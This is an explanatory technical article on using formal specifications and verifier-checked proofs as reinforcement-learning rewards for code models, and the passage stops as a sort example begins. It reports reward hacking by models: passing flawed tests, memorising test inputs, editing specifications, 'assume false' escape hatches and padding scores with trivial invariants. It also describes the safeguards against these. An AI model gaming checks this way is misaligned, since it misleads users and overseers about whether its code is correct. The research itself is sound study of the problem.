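# Formal specifications and verifier-checked code as rewards for programming models

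## What a verified program guarantees, and why it is used as a reward

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and other computer scientists developed the underlying logic from the 1960s on. For decades only specialists used the technique, because the proofs took so much work to write. In an MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) reports three to ten lines of proof per line of code in many published projects. Language models can now write a good deal of that proof, so verification is also used to train the models. A model writes a program together with its proof, a checker accepts or rejects the pair, and a training script turns the outcome into a reward.

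Most coding models learn from whether their programs pass a set of tests, which takes less work than formal verification. Whether verification is worth the extra work depends on how many errors the tests miss.

### Rewards from tests

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs which earned a high reward become more likely. For code the reward usually comes from unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on a share $e$ of all possible inputs, and a tester draws $n$ inputs at random. Each test misses the fault with probability $1-e$, so the program passes the whole suite with probability

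$$(1-e)^n.$$

A program that fails on one input in a thousand ($e = 0.001$) has about a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests ($n = 100$). Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 random tests. Many test suites have far fewer than 100 tests. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has about three per task, and a program that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs passes three random tests 73% of the time.

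The formula is a rough guide. It underestimates the value of tests written by people, who choose awkward inputs on purpose, which makes a real test worth more than a random one. It overestimates the value of tests used in training, because it assumes that the program was written without regard to the tests, whereas training selects programs for passing them. Training also usually runs the same tests on every attempt, so a wrong program that passes once will pass each time the model writes it.

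Tests often pass wrong code in real training data. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks in which a model fixes a reported issue in a real software project and hidden tests decide the reward. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong. The audit counted a patch as wrong only when two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it changed behaviour shared by the original code and the reference fix, so the count excludes fixes that were merely incomplete. The audit also judged the tests for 2,001 tasks, and in 55% of them at least one test rejected a reasonable fix, for example by calling a private helper function that the issue never mentioned.

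Training on such signals seems to make models more willing to exploit them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models. Only one model in each pair had gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. That model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. In the coding settings, the average increase was 301%. One of those settings gives the model a programming problem with one incorrect unit test among the correct ones, and counts a submission that passes them all as an exploit. Some of the increase comes from greater competence, since the models without this training often could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything.

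Passing visible tests tends to be a weaker sign of correctness in longer programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 systems-programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests that exercised each feature separately, but not the hidden tests that combined those features. Every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent submitted a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line hash table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too harsh on agents that worked honestly but built features that did not fit together, although the user gets a broken program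 either way.

The claim that leaky tests ruin training is too strong, at least for small models on short exercises. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same MBPP tasks under two rewards, one using the original three or so tests per task and the other using a replacement suite averaging 105. Nearly half of the programs that the original tests rewarded and the larger suite rejected had real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps, the model with the stricter reward led by only 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks. Zhang and colleagues also saw no detectable change in held-out scores when they added tests to SWE-Gym, although their new tests caught only a quarter of the known wrong patches. The argument for a stronger reward is better for capable models and large programs, where tests leave the most behaviour unchecked.

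Tests added as a remedy can themselves be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected the reference fix.

### A linear search, proved

A verifier proves that a program meets its specification for all allowed inputs, instead of testing it on a sample. The method below is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. It searches an array of integers for a value and returns the value's position, or the array's length if the value is absent. It follows an introductory example in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

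```
method Search(arr: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= arr.Length
  ensures pos < arr.Length ==> arr[pos] == key
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> arr[j] != key
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < arr.Length
    invariant 0 <= pos <= arr.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> arr[j] != key
  {
    if arr[pos] == key { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

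The three `ensures` lines are the specification, the formal statement of what the program must guarantee. Each is a postcondition, a condition the output must satisfy. They require that the returned position is between zero and the array's length, that a position inside the array holds the key, and that no earlier element equals the key. Together they allow only one result for each array, the position of the first match or, if there is none, the array's length. A specification can also contain preconditions, which state what the method may assume about its input. This search needs none, but a binary search would need a `requires` line stating that the array is sorted, and any code that called it would have to prove that its array was sorted.

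The assignments, the loop and the `if` in the body are the implementation. The two `invariant` lines are proof annotations, which do nothing when the program runs. An invariant is a fact that holds when the loop starts and after every pass. Dafny needs invariants because a loop can run any number of times, so it cannot examine the passes one by one. Dafny derives proof obligations from the annotated method, which are logical claims it must prove before it accepts the program.

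Some of these obligations concern the start of the loop, where `pos` is zero. Zero is within range, and no elements come before position zero, so the claim that none of them equals the key holds trivially.

Other checks concern a single pass through the loop. Dafny assumes that both invariants and the loop condition, `pos < arr.Length`, hold at the start of the pass, then considers two cases. If the current element equals the key, the method returns, and all three postconditions hold because the position is in range, the element there is the key, and the invariant rules out the key at any earlier position. If the current element differs from the key, `pos` goes up by one. Both invariants still hold, because `pos` was less than `arr.Length` before the increase and the element just passed is not the key.

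When the loop runs to its end, its condition is false, so `pos` is at least the array's length. The range invariant keeps `pos` from exceeding the length, so the two are equal. The postcondition about a position inside the array then does not apply, and the invariant about earlier elements covers the whole array, which is what "not found" should mean.

Dafny also checks that `arr[pos]` never reads outside the array and that the loop ends, though nobody wrote down either requirement. It proves that the loop ends by showing that `arr.Length - pos` shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero.

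Most of the difficulty lies in the annotations. The official Dafny guide builds up a similar search and shows what happens without them. With no invariants, Dafny reports that a postcondition might not hold, although the code is correct. With only the invariant about earlier elements, it reports that the invariant itself might read past the end of the array. Ma and colleagues gave a 35-billion-parameter model, before any of their training, correct Dafny programs with the annotations removed and asked it to restore them. It succeeded on 67.4% of the held-out programs, but on 3.1% when the programs were Python models of changes to real software projects.

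The resulting guarantee fits in one line. Write $P$ for the program, $\mathrm{Pre}$ for its preconditions and $\mathrm{Post}$ for its postconditions. Then

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \mathrm{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x, P(x)).$$

For the search, $x$ is an array together with a key, $P(x)$ is the position returned, and $\mathrm{Pre}(x)$ is always true. A unit test checks the right-hand side for one $x$. The proof covers infinitely many in a few lines because it uses an invariant that each pass of the loop preserves. If a program has a precondition, the guarantee does not cover inputs that violate it.

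When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier ignores the called method's body and relies only on its postconditions. The guide's example is an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. When code calls this method on 3, the verifier cannot prove that the result is 3, even though the body computes it.

### Two families of checker

Tools such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) translate an annotated program into proof obligations and pass them to an automatic SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver such as Z3. The solver determines whether any values of the variables could make a formula true, where the formula may involve integers, arrays and similar objects. To check an obligation, the verifier gives the solver its negation. If no values can make the negation true, the obligation holds for all values.

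This spares the author most of the proof, but it makes a rejection ambiguous, since the solver may have found a real bug or may have failed to find a proof in the time allowed. A person or a model looking at the error has to work out which. The reward is ambiguous too, because a correct program with a missing invariant is rejected just as a broken one is. Tests also reject correct programs, as the SWE-Gym audit showed, but usually because of an unstated requirement, which extra proof would not fix.

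Lean and Coq (now called Rocq) are proof assistants, an older kind of verification tool. A program is a function in the assistant's own language, its specification is a theorem about that function, and someone has to supply a complete proof of the theorem. Lean represents a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has that type. Most people build these terms with tactics, short commands that each construct part of the term. For example, given a hypothesis `h` that $a = b$, the tactic `exact h.symm` proves $b = a$ by swapping the two sides of `h`.

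A small program called the kernel checks the finished term, however it was produced. According to the Lean reference manual, tactics can therefore be large, clever and full of bugs without endangering the conclusion, because the kernel rejects any bad term they produce. The Rocq manual calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion. It keeps the trusted base small, meaning the software and assumptions that must be right for an accepted proof to be reliable. Dafny's trusted base is larger. It includes the translation from program to obligations and the solver, because normally no smaller program rechecks the solver's answer.

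A language model writing Dafny must find a few compact facts that let the solver finish, while in Lean it must often choose lemmas, manage hypotheses and construct the argument step by step. Tan reports that off-the-shelf models verified 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks in the Vericoding benchmark, a set of 12,504 formal specifications. Models have improved since, but the order is about what one would expect from how much of the proof each system leaves to its author.

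### A verifier in the training loop

Reinforcement learning with a verifier follows the same general procedure as reinforcement learning with tests. In Tan's first experiment, for example, each prompt contains a programming task in English, a formal specification in Dafny and a method with an empty body. The model writes a completion, a script inserts it into the file, and Dafny returns one of five outcomes: a parse error, a compile error, a verification error, a timeout, or "verified". The simplest verifier reward is 1 for "verified" and 0 for everything else.

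Ma and colleagues allow a longer exchange, with up to 20 turns per task. On each turn, the model can run the verifier, execute the program on an input of its choice, or submit an answer. After a failed check, it receives a list of the open obligations, with the kind and location of each, and can revise. This feedback covers two skills, which *AxDafny* (2026) distinguishes as program synthesis (writing the executable code) and proof synthesis (writing the invariants and assertions that verification needs). In the code-generation version of the task, the model must do both.

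Both projects use these scores to update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older method, PPO. For each prompt the model writes a group of attempts, commonly eight. The script scores every attempt and computes its advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The update then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely, with a limit on how far one step can move the model. If two attempts out of eight verify, the mean is 0.25, and each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 while each failure gets −0.58. PPO normally needs a second network to predict the final reward from a half-finished attempt, which is hard when the reward comes only at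 the end. GRPO uses the group average instead. However, if all the attempts in a group score the same, none is above average and the group doesn't change the model. In three runs on the original SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found differing rewards in only 2,365 of 3,840 groups. For proofs, the share of unusable groups can be much larger, because nearly every attempt may fail early in training.

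In a mixed group, GRPO gives a wrong program that passes its tests the same +1.73 as a right one. A verifier helps prevent this because its verdict covers every input that the preconditions allow, which is much of its appeal. It is also easy to automate, since it needs no human rater or reference solution, and with fixed settings it is meant to give the same answer each time. A learned reward model, a network trained to estimate how good an output is, also avoids the problem of limited test coverage, but it only approximates correctness. Ma and colleagues note that optimising against one drifts toward outputs that score well without being right.

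Training with verifier acceptance as the reward raised the verified rate of Ma and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out code-generation tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. This gain means more working software only to the extent that the programs the verifier accepts actually work.

### What acceptance depends on

The formula above is about one specification and one program text, under the logic that one checker implements. An accepted program works only if five conditions hold.

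1. The specification captures what its author meant. Tan separates the specification a task gives from the one its author intended, and acceptance establishes only that the program meets the given one. Without the postcondition about earlier elements, the search above could return the array's length every time and still verify.

2. The specification is still the one the task set. A model that writes the whole file can also edit the `ensures` lines. Ma and colleagues and Tan both guard against this by comparing the specification in the submitted file with the original.

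3. The proof assumes nothing that it was supposed to establish. Dafny, Lean and similar systems have escape hatches, constructs that make the checker accept a claim without proof. People use them legitimately as placeholders while a proof is under way. In training, a script has to search each submission for them, since one `assume false` in Dafny is enough to make everything after it provable.

4. The checker is right. It is software too, and training rewards whatever it accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, uses the term silent false positive for a case in which a reward checker accepts an answer that is wrong. Ray's experiments concern ordinary checkers of mathematical answers, structured data and unit tests, and a proof checker has a much stronger claim to be free of such cases. It still has a trusted base, and a bug there could let a false claim through.

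5. The program that runs matches the program that the checker verified. Between the two stand a compiler, libraries and an operating system, and sometimes a wider gap: in one of the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues use, the model proves properties of a Python program that stands in for the real project, and ordinary tests decide whether the patch to the project itself works.

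## Turning a verifier's verdict into a training signal

On hard tasks a verifier rejects nearly every attempt, and a GRPO group in which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing, even if one attempt was a single invariant short of a proof and another did not compile. If each attempt verifies with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains no success with probability

$$(1-p)^G.$$

At first, the largest model that Ma and colleagues trained could restore the annotations of only 3.1% of their Python programs. If every task had that success rate, 78% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The real share was probably higher, because tasks differ in difficulty and a few easy ones can supply most of the successes. Very easy tasks are nearly as wasteful, because when 95% of attempts verify, two thirds of groups contain no failure.

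When a verifier rejects a program, it also lists the proof obligations still open. Ma and colleagues compute their reward from that list.

### Counting obligations

Their scoring script sorts failures into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, loop invariants, termination, and safety (array bounds, null references, division by zero and similar checks). The category depends on the check that the verifier reports as failed, so a postcondition that fails because an invariant is too weak is recorded as a failed postcondition.

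Before the model's first attempt, the script also counts a task's obligations in each category. For code generation, where the model writes the program and its proof, the script runs the verifier on the specification with the method bodies removed. For annotation repair, where the model receives a correct program and writes only the annotations, it runs the verifier on that program without any annotations. In both cases it checks each obligation in isolation and counts those left unproved.

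These counts are the denominators for every attempt at the task. If the script counted the obligations in the submitted program instead, a model could raise its score by adding easy ones. A loop invariant of `true` always holds, so ten of them would count as ten proved obligations.

Write $N_c$ for the number of obligations in category $c$, $e_c$ for the number of failures that the verifier reports there, and $w_c$ for the category's weight. The obligation ratio is

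$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\; N_c - e_c)}{N_c},$$

where both sums run only over categories with $N_c > 0$. The maximum keeps an attempt with more failures than the original count from scoring below zero. A program that does not compile produces no list of failures and would score a perfect 1 under the formula, so the script gives it 0.

The weights differ between the two kinds of task:

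| Kind of obligation | Weight when writing code and proof | Weight when repairing annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preconditions | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loop invariants | 0.25 | 1 |
| Termination | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a code-generation task has two postconditions, four safety obligations and one termination obligation, and an attempt leaves one postcondition and one safety obligation unproved. It has proved half of the postconditions, three quarters of the safety obligations and the termination obligation, so

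$$\Omega = \frac{1.0 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 1}{1.0 + 0.5 + 0.25} = \frac{0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25}{1.75} \approx 0.64.$$

Another attempt that proves everything except the two postconditions scores $0.75/1.75 \approx 0.43$. With equal weights, the two attempts would score 0.75 and 0.67, although the second program may do nothing useful. Ma and colleagues found that with equal weights on DafnyBench, a program with trivial invariants and no proved postcondition received about the same reward as one that proved its postcondition in a simple case.

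If two attempts in a group of eight score 0.64 and the other six score 0.43, all eight fail verification, and a pass-or-fail reward would give no training signal. With the obligation ratio, GRPO gives the better two an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same advantages as in the earlier example where two of eight attempts verified. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the size of the differences, so it pushes as hard for a partial proof as for a complete one when no attempt in the group does better.

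A verification bonus restores the difference once a complete proof turns up. The score for an honest submission is

$$s = \Omega + 2 \cdot [\text{verified}],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the whole program verifies and 0 otherwise. Partial attempts therefore score between 0 and 1 and complete ones between 2 and 3. If one attempt in the group scores 3, two score 0.64 and five score 0.43, the advantages are about +2.63, −0.19 and −0.45. The partial attempts now fall below the average, and the model moves towards the finished proof. An audit subtracts enough from submissions that alter the specification or assume what they should prove to put them below honest failures.

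An episode (one whole attempt at a task) receives the score of its best submission, or −1.5 if it submits nothing. Without that penalty, the share of episodes with no submission rose during the first twenty training steps, because most early submissions scored near zero. Ma and colleagues also tried adding a second network to predict the reward, as PPO does. The network learned to predict the penalties, which are easy to detect from a program's surface features, but mostly failed to predict the obligation ratio. Training reward rose while the verified rate on held-out tasks fell.

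In one logged episode, the model had to restore the annotations of a method that reports whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. It first claimed that its running counter never exceeds one, which is false when there are duplicates. After reading the verifier's message, it replaced that claim with an invariant linking the counter to the returned flag, and it completed the proof in two more submissions. The ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.67 to 1.0 during the episode. Only the best submission counts, so the intermediate scores did not affect the reward of 3. The 0.67 would have affected the reward if the model had run out of turns at that point.

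### Hidden probes and a proof specialist

A specification states what a program must guarantee but not the intermediate facts that the proof needs. Supplying those facts is the whole task in annotation repair, so Ma and colleagues add hidden probes, which are extra obligations taken from a reference proof that the model never sees. For the linear search shown earlier, the reference proof has two invariants, that the position stays in range and that no earlier element equals the key. The script inserts each one as an assertion at the top of the loop and runs the verifier to check whether the model's own invariants prove it. An attempt that contains only the range invariant passes one probe and fails the other.

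Adding the reference invariants to the loop as further invariants would distort the measurement, though it would be simpler. The verifier assumes every invariant at the start of an iteration, so it would use an added invariant in proving that same invariant. Ma and colleagues tested both designs on programs whose only annotations were vacuous. Most of the reference invariants passed when inserted as invariants, and about a third as many passed when inserted as separate assertions.

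The script drops any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations, since passing it takes no work. On DafnyBench, this removes about two thirds of the probes and leaves most annotation-repair tasks with none. Code generation uses no probes, because the model writes its own program and there is no reference program to attach them to.

The 35-billion-parameter model was much better at writing code than at proving it, so Ma and colleagues first trained a copy on annotation repair alone and then froze its weights. During code-generation training, this proof specialist strips the annotations from each submission and writes its own. The script scores both versions and the episode keeps the better score, so a bad suggestion can't lower it. The agent also sees the specialist's version as feedback. In 165 of 1,589 held-out DafnyBench episodes, the agent's program failed verification with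 its own annotations but passed with the specialist's.

The agent did not seem to reduce its effort when the specialist was available. It wrote about seven lines of proof per program either way.

### What the graded reward achieved

Ma and colleagues trained open-weight Qwen models of five sizes, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, on tasks from DafnyBench and SWE-Proof. They held out 124 of DafnyBench's 750 code-generation tasks and 129 of its 782 annotation-repair tasks. SWE-Proof pairs 500 issues from real Python projects with Nagini programs that model the behaviour each fix requires. They held out 109 code-generation and 58 annotation-repair tasks from it. For the largest model, one training step on DafnyBench took about an hour on 32 GPUs, and a full run took roughly a week.

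The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks verified before and after training.

| Benchmark | Model size | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 1.7B | 10.5 → 22.6 | 13.9 → 27.0 |
| DafnyBench | 4B | 26.6 → 51.6 | 43.4 → 52.5 |
| DafnyBench | 8B | 38.7 → 53.2 | 43.4 → 53.3 |
| DafnyBench | 14B | 36.3 → 51.6 | 41.8 → 50.0 |
| DafnyBench | 35B | 67.4 → 76.7 | 66.1 → 93.5 |
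| SWE-Proof | 35B | 3.1 → 68.8 | 56.3 → 100 |

The code-generation figures include the specialist's contribution. When Ma and colleagues trained and tested the 35-billion-parameter model without the specialist, it reached 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof, which are better measures of what one model can do alone.

All the "after" figures are also biased upwards, probably by a few points, because Ma and colleagues evaluated each model on the held-out tasks every five steps and reported the best checkpoint's score on those same tasks. Runs lasted 110 to 185 steps, so each reported score is the highest of between 20 and 40. With 124 tasks, one task is worth 0.8 points, and the standard error of a single score near 70% is about four points. The bias is small beside a gain of 27 points, but it matters more for some of the comparisons below.

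To find out how much the graded score contributed, Ma and colleagues trained the 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench with a binary reward, 1 for an honest verified program and 0 otherwise, and kept the environment, hyperparameters and number of steps the same. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the benchmark's solutions.

| Training signal (35B, DafnyBench) | Annotation repair | Code generation |
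|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

In code generation, the model trained with the graded reward solved 28 more of the 124 tasks than the model trained with the binary reward, a gap far too large for checkpoint selection to explain. In annotation repair, it solved two more of the 129 tasks, which is no evidence of a difference.

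Ma and colleagues attribute the large gap to groups in which every attempt fails. These groups can't fully explain it, because the untrained model verified about the same share of tasks in annotation repair as in code generation, so groups without a success should have been about as common in both. The difference may partly arise because most DafnyBench repair tasks have no hidden probes, which limits what the graded reward can add. The binary reward also gives zero to both an honest failure and an altered specification, so the comparison tests the whole scoring rule, not just partial credit. Each result comes from one run.

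The low score for supervised fine-tuning is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. The model learned from at most a few hundred finished programs, each presented as a single answer, and then had to work over many turns with a verifier that kept returning errors.

The best evidence for partial credit is annotation repair on SWE-Proof, where training raised the model's verification rate from only 3.1% to 68.8%, although Ma and colleagues report no run with a binary reward on the same tasks. Partial credit was not enough for the smaller models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, none of which got above 3.4% on these tasks at any point in training.

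Much of what the models learned was to keep trying after a failed submission. Early in the SWE-Proof repair run, 9.1% of episodes whose first submission failed ended in a verified program, and late in the run 48.8% did. On DafnyBench code generation, this rate rose from 38.2% to 53.7%. The models abandoned up to 17% of episodes after a failed submission early on, and almost none by the end.

Some of this carries over to tasks outside the training data. Ma and colleagues tested the 35-billion-parameter models on versions of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, in three verification languages. Success at code generation rose from 67.9% to 92.4% in Dafny and from 40.7% to 54.4% in Nagini. In Verus, which was not in the training data, the Dafny-trained model improved from 17.2% to 36.6%. This gain came from its well-formed programs verifying much more often, even though the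 share of its turns with no action that the environment could run rose from 51.0% to 70.4%. Success at annotation repair in Verus rose only from 9.5% to 13.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

General-purpose models do as well or better without this training. Under the same protocol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% of the held-out DafnyBench code-generation tasks and 95.4% of the annotation-repair tasks. The trained Qwen model scored much lower on repair, at 76.7%, which suggests that writing proofs was still its weak point.

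### Rewards from proof assistants

Proofs in Lean or Rocq often run to more than a hundred lines for a short program, and the checker rejects a proof if any step is wrong. This makes complete successes rarer and partial credit more attractive.

In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prove programs correct in Lean. The model splits the main theorem into smaller lemmas, then proves each one. Only the splitting step receives a graded reward, which has two parts.

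One part is a validity gate. Lean must accept a proof of the main theorem from the proposed lemmas, and a random tester must find no counterexample to any of them. Without the tester, a model could propose a false lemma that makes the main theorem easy to prove, but the lemma itself would be impossible to prove. The tester caught at least one false lemma in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark.

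The other part measures how much simpler the lemmas are. Let $d(G)$ be the number of logical and program operators in the theorem $G$, and $d(L_i)$ the number in lemma $L_i$. The reward for a valid split is

$$\max\!\left(1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)},\; 0\right), \qquad \bar d = T \log \sum_i e^{d(L_i)/T}.$$

The quantity $\bar d$ is a smoothed maximum, so the score depends mostly on the hardest lemma. $T$ sets the amount of smoothing. In an example from Li and colleagues, a theorem about finding the one unrepeated number in a list has 18 operators and splits into two lemmas with 7 and 8 operators. With $T = 1$, $\bar d$ is about 8.3 and the reward is about 0.54.

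Counting operators is a crude measure of difficulty, but it works fairly well. On Verina, a benchmark of 189 introductory programming tasks, the score ranked a randomly chosen solved task as simpler than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 90% of the time.

Li and colleagues dropped the binary reward for proving the lemmas because, when they combined it with the graded reward, the graded reward dominated and the model stopped improving at proofs. They instead train the model on successful proofs, either its own or, when it fails repeatedly, a stronger model's. They use Lean's verdict to select these training examples, but not in the reinforcement learning.

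The finished system proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three benchmarks, compared with 23.8% for the best earlier prover, but the finished system had a much larger search budget. Reinforcement learning contributed little of the improvement. On Verina, it added between 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points when the number of tries was the same before and after training. With 32 tries per task, the gain was five tasks, in a single training run.

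Most of the gain came from the search procedure and from supervised training on about 430,000 examples written by frontier models. Ma and colleagues found the reverse ranking, with supervised training hurting performance and reinforcement learning producing nearly all the gain. The difference is probably due largely to the amount of data and to Li and colleagues collecting their examples in the format the model would later use.

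Lean can also show which tactic in a proof went wrong. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use this to reward individual tactics as well as the whole proof. They penalize a tactic by 0.1 if it causes an error and by 0.05 if it is only partly valid.

Small penalties of this kind can encourage a model to overuse unhelpful tactics, as Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024) describe for Coq in *QEDCartographer*. If a model is rewarded for making the goal simpler, it may learn to apply `exfalso` every time, which replaces the goal with "False". That goal is about as simple as possible but usually impossible to prove. If the model is penalized for errors, it may learn to repeat `simpl`, which never fails but soon stops making progress.

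Sanchez-Stern and colleagues avoid hand-set rewards by learning how many steps remain. They give an obligation that needs $n$ more steps the value $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ in their example, and give a state with several open obligations the product of their values. The training target for a state $s$ is then

$$V(s) = \max_a\; \gamma \prod_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $a$ ranges over the available tactics and $s'$ over the obligations that the tactic leaves open. To prove that $n + 0 = n$, induction creates a base case that needs one step, worth 0.9, and a recursive case that needs five, worth 0.59. Their product is 0.53, or $0.9^6$, the value of a state six steps from the end. No value exceeds 1, so creating extra obligations can never raise the product. A tactic that closes an obligation leaves nothing to multiply, and the empty product of 1 rewards it without any separate bonus.

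This method proved 21.4% of the test theorems in CoqGym, a collection of 124 open-source Coq projects, compared with 19.8% for the best earlier search tool. Reinforcement learning trained only the part that chooses where to search next, while a separate model, trained on human proofs, proposed the tactics. Newer provers use language models for both tasks. In *RAIN* (2026), a language model writes and repairs Rocq proofs while a surrounding program supplies the current proof state. This system succeeds substantially more often than earlier provers.

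### Correct proofs that the verifier rejects

When Dafny, Verus or Nagini rejects a program and proof that are both correct, the solver is usually the cause. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones et al., 2026) gives the example of a short Verus function that finds an upper bound for the numbers in a vector. Verus turns the function's one loop into three queries. The query for one pass through the loop is about 6,000 lines long, because Verus adds a long list of general facts about vectors and other standard constructs. Many of these facts begin with "for all", and the solver has to guess which cases to try. It is not guaranteed to finish, so every verifier needs a time limit.

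A solver's time limit can decide the verdict. Shah and colleagues ran several solvers on 4,086 Verus queries from already verified projects, so every failure was a false rejection. When set to record a proof of each answer, Z3 solved 82.7% of the queries within 10 seconds and 97.7% within 60. Recording proofs slows Z3 down, and without it Z3 solved nearly all the queries. But the projects' developers had revised their proofs until Z3 accepted them, and a model's first draft hasn't been revised this way.

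Time limits on the verifier are short during training. Ma and colleagues allow 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 for Nagini, and treat a timeout as a failure. Kim and Yun allow 15 seconds in Lean, where checking a proof usually doesn't involve a solver but can still be slow. Shorter limits may not save much time. In Ma and colleagues' runs, verifier calls overlapped with text generation, and lowering the limit did not shorten a training step.

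Correct work does run into these limits. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models propose loop invariants and found that the solver sometimes timed out even when the invariant was correct. Timeouts are also a poor basis for partial credit. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) notes that a Dafny timeout often gives no hint of which obligation needs more work. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports the same difficulty in Verus, where a resource-limit error looks the same whether the proof is wrong or the solver just needed more resources. Checking each obligation in isolation, as Ma and colleagues do, should help the script tell these cases apart, although the time limit still applies to the whole call.

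Solvers can also change their verdict on a query whose meaning has not changed. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) measured this on 17,043 queries from six verification projects. For each query, it tested 60 variants with shuffled assertions, 60 with renamed symbols and 60 with different random seeds for the solver. It called a query unstable if the solver's success rate was between 5% and 95%, or if the three kinds of change led to different classifications. It did not count queries whose successful runs finished close to the time limit, because the limit could explain their failures. With the newest version of Z3 tested, 2.6% of queries were unstable, and in one project 5.0% were.

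The cause is often a single "for all" statement. In *Cazamariposas*, a later study of 615 unstable queries from Dafny, F* (another verification language) and Verus projects, Zhou, Shah and colleagues traced 61% to one quantified formula among the thousands in the query. The solver either tried too many cases of that formula and ran out of time, or missed the one case it needed. One Verus lemma was unstable because of an unrelated function in an imported library. Hiding that function's definition fixed the proof, but nothing in the lemma or the error message pointed the programmer to it.

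The 2.6% rate may understate the problem because it comes from finished projects, whose authors had already repaired the proofs that failed. Hard queries are also less stable. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested about 60,000 query variants and found that running times varied more, relative to their average, for queries that took longer. On queries from one family of program-checking tools, Z3 was unstable on 8% of a random sample and on 29% of a sample chosen for difficulty. None of their queries came from Dafny or Verus, so the figures may not carry over. If the pattern holds for those tools, false rejections are most common on the hard tasks where successes are already rare.

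In training, a false rejection wastes an attempt and can also make the model less likely to produce a correct proof. Suppose two attempts in a group of eight are correct and the solver times out on one of them. With a binary reward, the rejected proof's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, the same as for the six wrong attempts, while the accepted proof's advantage rises to +2.65. An agent with turns left can recover by editing the proof and trying again. The edit need not improve the proof, since renaming a variable is sometimes enough to change the verdict.

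A time limit or an unlucky variable name can make a sound solver miss a proof that exists, but it can't make the solver accept a false claim. Tests can both reject correct code and accept incorrect code. The solver's false rejections encourage a model to write proofs that the solver can finish quickly, which is a reasonable habit to learn because slow proofs are the most likely to break when someone edits the code.

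## How a formal specification can fail to say what was meant

A verifier compares a program with the specification in the file, so a mistake in the specification carries over into the reward. To define such a mistake, let $D$ be the set of inputs that the task's author has in mind, and write $I(x, y)$ when the author would call $y$ a right answer for $x$. A specification is too weak if it accepts a wrong answer for some input it allows:

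$$\exists x \in D,\ \exists y:\quad \mathrm{Pre}(x) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Post}(x, y) \,\wedge\, \neg I(x, y).$$

If a specification accepts a wrong output $y$ for even one input $x$, a wrong program can meet it. If we add a line that returns $y$ whenever the input is $x$ to any program that meets the specification, the new program still meets it but gives the wrong answer for $x$.

### Specifications that accept wrong answers

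The Dafny method below is supposed to sort a list of integers. The notation `|b|` means the length of `b`.

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
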